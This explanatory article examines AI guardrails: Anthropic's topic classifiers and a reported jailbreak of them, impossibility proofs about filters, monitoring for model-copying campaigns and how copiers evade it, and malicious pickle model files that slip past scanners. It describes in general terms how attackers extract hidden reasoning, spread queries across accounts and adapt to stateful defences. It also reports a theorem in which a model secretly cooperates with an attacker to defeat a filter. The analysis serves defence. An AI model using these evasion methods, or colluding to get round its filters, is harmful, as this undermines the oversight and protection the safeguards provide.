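Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for a wider range of subjects. Besides weapons, they cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI models. Selected organisations can use the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed.

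When a request triggers one of the new classifiers in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a stated reason by default, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Falling back to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, which allowed Anthropic to block much more. The classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests.

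The biology classifier was especially broad. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" went to Opus. The safeguard for AI development was at first invisible, so users couldn't know to report a false alarm. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable's answers on that subject without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, it switched to a visible fallback.

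Amazon researchers soon got Fable 5, despite its cybersecurity safeguards, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

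Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. The company deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and it says the Amazon technique bypassed the block only on requests within that margin. It distinguishes such cases from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and from universal ones. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

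Anthropic nevertheless retrained the classifier, which now blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The retrained classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic has since relaxed the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the biology list with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Research in areas such as virology and toxicology still goes to a weaker model. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Part of this drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Neither announcement gives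 a detection rate, so readers can't check whether the classifiers now miss more attacks.

Anthropic says tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, some of them run by outside organisations, found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations with a beneficial use in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2 instead.

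### Why a narrow firewall can do better

Adaptive attackers easily got past most general-purpose detectors, whereas Anthropic's testers needed many thousands of queries to find each serious vulnerability in its classifiers. The tests had different goals, so the results aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect Anthropic's classifiers to be harder to get past.

The definition of harm probably matters most. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so a classifier can judge them from the text alone, but it can't judge a fraudster's repair estimate that way. A narrow subject also leaves more room for caution, because few customers ask about it. That advantage shrinks as the subject broadens, as biologists found when Fable 5 came out.

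Anthropic can also inspect the answer, so a jailbreak has to get a prompt past the input check and then produce an answer that is useful but looks harmless. Without classifiers, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of prompts from the 2025 testers. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. An outside vendor can check answers too, but it can't use a probe without access to the model's activations.

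Because Anthropic runs the service, it can also retrain a classifier within weeks of learning about a new attack. It can look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests and close the account before a long attack succeeds. For this monitoring, it initially required 30 days' storage of all Fable 5 traffic. It has since exempted eligible business customers while it builds a system that keeps the data under their control.

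Few buyers of a commercial firewall could match the testing, either. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme, and in the month before Fable 5's launch it doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

### What the classifiers don't cover

These classifiers offer little protection against prompt injection, since an email that sends a customer's file to a stranger contains nothing about weapons or hacking. Anthropic tests resistance to injection separately and reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than the company's earlier models on an outside benchmark. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in a chatbot with preset questions, and note that results might differ in other uses.

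This approach also can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. The classifiers run on the company's servers, alongside the model. Someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers, and the company can't stop them by retraining a classifier or closing their account.

The same is true if someone steals the weights. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 acknowledges that a determined and highly capable state attacker could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

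## A NIST proof about the limits of guardrails

Even Anthropic's heavily tested classifiers had serious vulnerabilities. On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that some attack will always get through. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who wrote the proof, said there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The trade press repeated the claim, including Help Net Security in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

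The claim may well be true of any filter that people would want to use, but Vassilev's proof doesn't establish it. The proof is about the length of computer programs, and it never connects that length to whether a prompt gets past a filter.

### Blocked prompts, the checker and program length

The proof is in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. It assumes that an organisation has a policy on which prompts its AI system should accept, and that the system is an ideal one that can read prompts of any length. The policy blocks some prompts, and Vassilev argues that there are infinitely many of them. If there weren't, one blocked prompt would be the longest, but adding a harmless sentence about the weather to the front of it would produce a longer prompt that the policy should also block.

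Vassilev next introduces a checker, which receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The checker represents guardrails of every kind, from the cleaning of training data to output filters. In his example, it might verify that the policy deems a certain prompt, *x*, unacceptable.

The proof uses a different statement, that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits. Some long prompts can be printed by short programs, such as a brief loop that prints the word "please" a million times. But a program that prints a million random characters has to contain more or less all of them, because they have no pattern that would allow a shorter program.

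This reasoning comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who used it in 1974 to restate Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel had shown that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

### A short program that prints a "long" prompt

The statement about program length is true of many blocked prompts. There are only 14 programs of one to three bits (2 + 4 + 8), and each outputs at most one prompt. So among any 15 blocked prompts, at least one needs a program longer than three bits. The same reasoning works for every *n*, since there are finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer and infinitely many blocked prompts.

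Once *n* is large enough, though, the checker can never confirm the statement for any particular prompt. Suppose *n* is a million. Someone writes a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs a program of more than a million bits, and prints that prompt.

Suppose the code for this search, including the checker, takes up 50,000 bits. Writing the number one million takes another 20, so the whole program is 50,020 bits long. If the search ever found a proof, this 50,020-bit program would print a prompt that had been proved to need more than a million bits. The checker accepts only true statements, so this can't happen. The search must therefore run forever, and the checker never accepts a proof that a particular blocked prompt needs more than a million bits, even though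 infinitely many of them do.

A bigger checker doesn't solve the problem. Making *n* ten times larger adds only three or four bits to the search program, so for a checker of any size, a large enough *n* exceeds the program's length.

This part of the argument works for the ideal system. It shows that anything that proves only true statements, including an AI, will fail to prove some truths about program length.

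### The missing step to a jailbreak

Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". This doesn't follow, because a filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Take a request for bomb-making instructions followed by a million random characters. The checker might never be able to prove that no short program prints this prompt, but a filter could block it based on its first line. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks, so they don't evade it.

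The proof does not depend on the prompts being harmful. Every step would still work if the blocked prompts were an infinite collection of harmless questions about gardening.

A filter with a single rule, to refuse every prompt, is a counterexample to the headline because no attack gets through it. There are still truths about program length that no checker can prove, so the existence of such truths can't imply that some attack succeeds. A less extreme filter for the insurer's assistant might accept only 20 prewritten questions. Customers would get some use from it, and nobody could get a new prompt past it.

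The headline therefore needs the premise that the filter also lets harmless prompts through. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes this, since it requires the system to process acceptable prompts as well as block unacceptable ones, but no step of the proof relies on it. The filter has to accept every harmless prompt, or at least a very wide range of them, because the list of 20 questions shows that a little usefulness isn't enough.

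Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length, but that proof has a gap of its own. If short programs can output all the blocked prompts, the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because a checker can't verify a falsehood, but the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't verify.

Vassilev estimates four characters per token, so a prompt of a million tokens has about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. A program that produces such a prompt never needs to be much longer than that, because it can simply contain the prompt. The contradiction requires *n* to be larger than the search program, which includes the checker. A checker as large as the 86-million-weight version of Meta's PromptGuard would take up about 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. For any *n* above that, the statement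 is false of every prompt of up to a million tokens, so there is no contradiction.

Vassilev's better argument for the headline doesn't involve Gödel. Language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers have a practically unlimited number of ways to exploit this ambiguity, and nobody could test every prompt a modern model accepts. This is a good reason to expect filters to fail, and the adaptive attacks on published defences support it, but it isn't a mathematical proof.

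### Follow-ups and a sounder theorem

No published rebuttal of Vassilev's proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A follow-up, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), credits Vassilev as its inspiration and states the assumptions more carefully. Hasan shows that, once *n* is large enough, no sound proof system can prove both that an AI's behaviour complies with a policy and that describing that behaviour requires a program longer than *n*. He concludes that no such system can certify all complex, compliant behaviour.

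The conclusion has the same weakness as Vassilev's. If the policy is that every answer must end with a full stop, a checker can confirm compliance for any answer, however complex, by looking at the last character. Only the part about program length is unprovable, and the checker doesn't need it.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, supply the premises needed for a valid argument. They consider filters on a model's outputs and assume that the model can produce any finite text. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an output is forbidden.

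Software can perfectly enforce a ban on listed phrases, but not a ban on programs that would ever carry out a harmful action, because the second is undecidable: no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved, is true.

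For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, its developers could add a list of exceptions and have a perfect filter, which is impossible. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs. For example, a filter that refuses everything makes all its mistakes on permitted outputs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to real models, because their answers have a maximum length. The number of possible answers is therefore finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle: a long enough table could list every forbidden answer. Amer and colleagues show that no general method can produce these filters for an undecidable policy, but it might still be possible to build a particular one.

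They also find that software can sometimes control actions perfectly, even though it can't judge text perfectly. A monitor that sees each action of a running program, and can stop it, can enforce a ban on listed actions without predicting anything. This supports limiting what an agent can do, as long as the operator can list the harmful actions and the monitor sees them all. Those conditions weren't both met with EchoLeak.

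### What Pérez-Acle adds about agents

Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI agent and decides whether it may run. For a ban such as "never open the safe", running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program, because a violation might always come at the next step. He also shows that any sound rulebook of *n* bits fails to certify some safe program of about *n* bits. A longer rulebook can certify more programs, but it will still miss some safe program of about its own length.

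A time limit makes the question answerable. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. One that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

A gatekeeper can still give a useful guarantee if it doesn't have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The insurer could limit its agent to a few simple, recognisable kinds of program and reject the rest. The Linux kernel does something similar with eBPF extensions, which run only if a verifier can prove them safe.

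Pérez-Acle's simulations give some idea of how often tests miss unsafe programs that nobody designed to evade them. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. Among the longest unsafe programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. These rates are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because someone who knows the length of the test can write a program that does nothing unsafe until the test ends.

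### Filters that rewrite prompts

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) make the usefulness premise explicit. They prove that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't do all three of these things: leave every safe prompt unchanged, change the result only slightly when the prompt changes slightly, and make every result safe.

Suppose each prompt has a danger score, and prompts below 0.5 count as safe. The defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, including a series scoring 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on that approaches a prompt at exactly 0.5. If the defence responds smoothly to small changes, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe. The theorem therefore guarantees only a borderline failure. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that danger rises steeply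 near the threshold.

A computer has checked Bhatt and colleagues' proofs, but their theorem has little bearing on most AI firewalls. They acknowledge that it doesn't cover hard blocklists, output filters or systems that reject prompts.

### When the filter has less computing power than the model

A theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to commercial detectors because it concerns filters that are much faster than the model they protect. The 2026 conference version is titled *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

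Ball and colleagues assume that the filter can't see inside the model and runs significantly faster than the model does. They also require the filter to accept ordinary, harmless prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that refuses everything. Their cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

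Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts work because the model has time for a computation that the filter can't finish. A filter with enough time could find the answer, so the problem is not undecidable.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that Claude or GPT is one. Ball and colleagues admit that their model behaves in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but their conclusion that outside filters can't achieve safety is too broad. They have ruled out a method that would produce a reliable fast filter for every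 possible model, but a particular model might still have one.

They also prove that even a prompt filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the model secretly cooperates with the attacker. An output filter can fail in the same way, but that theorem uses a definition of harm built for the proof, which the filter has no access to. They prove limits for filters that rewrite prompts, too.

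Most commercial detectors seem to fit the assumptions about prompt filters, since they are small, fast and separate from the model. Anthropic's probe doesn't, because it reads the model's internal activations. A filter as powerful as the model would also fall outside the main theorem, but it would be expensive. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone who trusted such a filter would still need the untrusted model.

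### NIST's advice

NIST uses Vassilev's proof to argue that companies should not treat security as a task they can finish. It recommends that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly search for new adversarial prompts, and that developers keep updating their guardrails against what the teams find. It also wants organisations to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack too expensive for attackers.

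This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Vassilev's argument applies equally to a policy that is updated every day and one that never changes, so it can't show that updating helps. Experiments provide better evidence. For example, Qi and colleagues' detector became harder to fool with repeated retraining.

The advice would be right even if a perfect filter were possible, because an organisation couldn't assume it had one and would still have to test its filter and prepare for it to fail.

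### Failure rates and the attacker's costs

None of these theorems gives the failure rate of a real filter. Amer and colleagues prove that a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still have an average error arbitrarily close to zero. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, though nobody may know how to build it. A filter with a low average error can still be seriously weak, because attackers choose the unusual cases where it fails.

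Amer and colleagues therefore calculate the loss from attacks separately. They get a minimum for the expected loss per request by multiplying the share of requests that come from attackers by the chance that an attacker succeeds and by the smallest loss from a success. Suppose the insurer handles a million requests a day, 1 in 10,000 is an attack, and each success costs at least $1,000. The insurer would lose at least $10,000 a day on average with a filter that lets through 10% of attacks, and at least $1,000 with one that lets through 1%.

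Both filters are imperfect, so the insurer can't use the theorems to determine which one it has bought. Only testing can show that, and the testers would also need to record how many queries, accounts and hours each successful attack took. A filter that fails after three tries and one that fails after 800,000 are both breakable in theory, but far fewer attackers have the resources to break the second.

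## Watching query patterns for attempts to copy a model

The attacks described so far all have to get something harmful past a filter. Someone who wants to copy a model may need only a very large number of its ordinary answers to train another model on. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic and Google both forbid outsiders from distilling their models without permission.

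Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

A firewall that judges each request alone has little chance of detecting an attempt to copy a model. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with its full reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts, so this one becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

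### The disclosures and the replies

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them. The numbers of accounts come from particular operations, so they don't always cover the whole period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
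| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two are SenseTime and MiniMax. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already told US senators about Alibaba in June, when it counted 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September count is five times as large for an overlapping period. The campaign may have grown over the summer, or Anthropic may have found more of it later.

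Other American companies report the same problem. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers all over the world.

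The White House took up the accusations in an April memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a sixth company, StepFun, in a joint advisory on distillation. The advisory contains at least one obvious mistake, because it dates DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released.

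The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times about the June accusation when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. China's government has also rejected the claims. In July it insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), and in September its commerce ministry called the US agencies'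 accusations groundless.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't check its counts. Its attributions are fairly specific, though. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a rival gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven and that most distillation is fairly harmless work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. Some of the traffic in the September report fits that description, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up output it had already collected.

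### What a monitor compares

To find a copying campaign, the provider has to compare requests with each other. It can start by using software to measure how close prompts are in meaning, as a vector database does with documents. If the copier fills in a template with thousands of different tasks, the prompts form a tight cluster even if no two are identical.

An unusually narrow or broad range of subjects can also reveal an attempt to copy a model. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of queries concentrated in a few areas that are valuable for training, such as coding. Google inferred the purpose of the campaign it examined from the breadth of the questions. In both cases, it helps to compare the queries with what ordinary customers ask.

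Timing is often harder to disguise. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

Finally, the provider can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, network address or technical detail in the requests. Copiers try to avoid these links by buying access from proxy services, which resell Claude through accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The agencies also want model companies and cloud platforms to share what they find, because a campaign spread across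 several of them may look small to each.

### Why a limit per account fails

Suppose a competitor wants 60,000 answers from the insurer's assistant in 30 days, or 2,000 a day. The insurer can set an alarm for any account that asks more than 200 questions a day, or a stricter one at 50.

| Accounts used | Questions per account per day | Alarm at 200 | Alarm at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
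| 20 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 50 | 40 | No | No |

The stricter limit catches the competitor with 20 accounts, but it also catches an honest insurance broker who asks 80 questions a day. The competitor can get back under it by opening 30 more accounts.

If the competitor pays for the 50 accounts with five cards, the insurer can total the questions by card and find 400 a day on each. But a brokerage that pays for 20 employees who each ask 20 questions a day also reaches 400, so the insurer has to look at the content to tell them apart. The brokerage's questions depend on its clients' problems, while the competitor's might cover the policy handbook section by section in the same format. If the competitor uses a different card for each account, content and timing may be the only ways left to link the accounts.

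The real campaigns spread their queries over enough accounts to stay under most per-account limits. Anthropic's figures, divided evenly across accounts and days, average about 860 exchanges per account per day at Alibaba's peak, 280 for Zhipu's ten-day operation and 13 for Xiaomi's. Moonshot's ten-day operation, which passed its own customers' questions to Claude, averaged fewer than six. A programmer using a coding agent could easily exceed all of these rates except Alibaba's.

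### Earlier systems for image classifiers

Researchers studied sequences of queries before chatbots became popular, mostly to protect image classifiers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measured how far each new image was from the customer's earlier ones. In normal use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The copying methods of the time generated many images by altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve and set off an alarm. PRADA detected every copying attack then known, with no false positives in the tests, but it examined each customer separately.

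Two later systems were designed to detect a different kind of probing, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image until the classifier mislabels it. This usually takes many nearly identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each customer's queries and flagging any that were too close to several earlier ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compared compact fingerprints of images across all accounts, so opening more accounts no longer helped the attacker.

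These results did not hold when attackers adapted. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues first used the system's rejections to learn how similar two queries could be without being rejected, then kept later queries just far enough apart. This raised attack success rates against recent defences, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

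Copying a language model should be even harder to detect by query similarity alone. Someone probing an image classifier needs to send near-duplicate images, but someone copying a language model benefits from varied prompts and can have another model rewrite each one.

No one seems to have published an independent test of how well a language-model provider's monitoring detects copiers who adapt to it. However, one company trying to copy Claude tested its safeguards by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

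### Making the answers less useful

Monitoring finds copiers only after they start, so Anthropic has also tried to reduce what they can collect. It concentrates on the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer, which is especially valuable for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. 许 does not report the student's score before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the benefit the summaries remove.

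Customers therefore receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, along with a readable summary. Their software sends the encrypted part back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. People trying to copy the model found that they could get Claude to write out the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation or moving the encrypted part to a new one.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure. The server now checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back with exactly the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and otherwise returns an error. This check began with accounts opened from 31 August 2026 and covers all developers' accounts on Claude Fable 5.2. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, so a copier whose account Anthropic has closed can't simply continue with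 the same reasoning from an unlinked account.

Checking each request on its own does help with this part of the problem, because a request to translate or copy out hidden reasoning looks suspicious by itself. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block such requests. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged them for blocked requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. That figure measures "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to a company statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It doesn't cover Claude's final answers, which copiers can still train on, or extraction that Anthropic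 doesn't know about.

### How much monitoring can prevent

Monitoring makes it harder to copy a model. 许 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, so that it can close the whole group at once. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

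But closing an account doesn't recover the answers it has already collected, and at Alibaba's peak, a day's delay would have let it collect nearly 3 million more exchanges. When Anthropic closed one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of Fable's safeguards, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it considered less protected. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop the practice, and these switches support that view.

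Some copying produces no suspicious queries. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of real users' conversations with Claude from third parties that had saved them. Those users wrote their own prompts for ordinary tasks, so their requests would look normal however carefully Anthropic compared them.

Monitoring also gives honest users less privacy, because the provider has to keep and compare their requests. The September report shows how much the provider can learn. Among the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. The people who submitted this material thought they were using a Chinese model.

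Researchers are among the customers most likely to look like copiers, because a safety test may send thousands of variations on one prompt. Businesses that run automated jobs overnight may look suspicious too. According to 许, the classifier that protects Claude's reasoning wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could mean up to 1,000 in every million harmless ones. That rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic closes an honest customer's account. Developers who were never flagged may also have to rewrite software that shortens old messages or changes tools during a conversation.

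The US agencies recommend a less visible response, subtly altering the answers when a provider suspects copying. Google says its own defences can make a student model perform worse. Altering answers avoids revealing which requests the provider has detected, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying may rely on a worse answer without knowing there is anything to appeal.

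## Hugging Face and the search for malicious code in model files

An attacker can also reach the insurance company before its assistant answers any questions, by hiding code in a model that the company downloads. The code runs when the company loads the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models that researchers have found on Hugging Face that collect details of the computer, steal login credentials or open a reverse shell, which lets an outsider type commands on the computer.

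Nearly all of these models use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving data. PyTorch, the main software for building models, uses it by default. Several scanners look for malicious pickle files, but researchers have repeatedly got attacks past them. The attacks succeed either because the scanner reads the file differently from the program that loads it, or because they use a function that isn't on the scanner's list of forbidden functions.

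### How a saved model can run a program

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. The loader carries them out one at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile with the newest item on top. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives the example of a file that stores one line of text:

| Instruction | What the loader does |
|---|---|
| PROTO | Notes which version of the format the file uses |
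| FRAME | Notes the size of the block that follows |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Puts the text "data I want to share with a friend" on the stack |
| MEMOIZE | Remembers the text in case a later instruction needs it |
| STOP | Returns the top item on the stack and finishes |

This file can't do any harm. But programmers also need to save objects more complicated than text and numbers, so pickle has instructions that call functions. For example, a file that stores the complex number 3 + 4i contains a GLOBAL instruction, which fetches Python's `complex` function, then the numbers 3 and 4, and then a REDUCE instruction, which calls the function with those numbers.

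The ordinary loader will call any function installed on the computer, including functions that delete files or start other programs. A pickle file can't contain its own functions, but this hardly limits an attacker, because some of Python's built-in functions run any text as code. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a file that prints a taunting message and then returns the expected data. A real attack could also return the expected data, so the victim would have a working model and see no sign of trouble.

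A scanner avoids the danger by listing the instructions without running them. In the file for the complex number, it would find a reference to `complex` and an instruction to call it. It then has to determine whether loading a model could legitimately require that function.

### Forbidden functions, permitted functions and learned detection

Picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, each have a list of forbidden functions and flag any file that refers to one. Most harmless models don't need those functions, but an attack that uses an unlisted function gets through.

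Other tools allow only listed functions. PyTorch's restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, blocks calls to anything outside a short list. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, also checks files against a list of permitted functions. These lists leave attackers far fewer functions to use, but they also prevent unusual models from loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular model repositories on Hugging Face that offered only pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model would not load under PyTorch's list. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restricted loader off.

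Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library of the things a model file may refer to, and a much shorter list of the functions it may call. To make these lists, PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the model, and works out which types of object a model can contain, which types those can contain, and so on. For flair, a text-analysis library, the first list has 1,186 entries and the second has 62. If a file refers to something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the unlisted item is just a leftover record of its training.

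*SafePickle*, by Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), describes a scanner that calculates what percentage of a file's instructions are of each type and gives the percentages to a classifier trained on labelled files. Because the scanner ignores function names, an attacker can't evade it just by finding an unlisted function. Padding the file might work, though, because adding instructions could reduce a single function call from 10% of the file (one in ten) to 0.1% (one in a thousand). Ohayon and colleagues leave testing this kind of manipulation to future work.

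Kellas and colleagues compared tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, and Ohayon and colleagues later used almost the same collection. The table combines both studies' results and includes ModelTracer, a research tool that loads a model file and monitors what the file does.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 89% | 6% | Kellas and colleagues |
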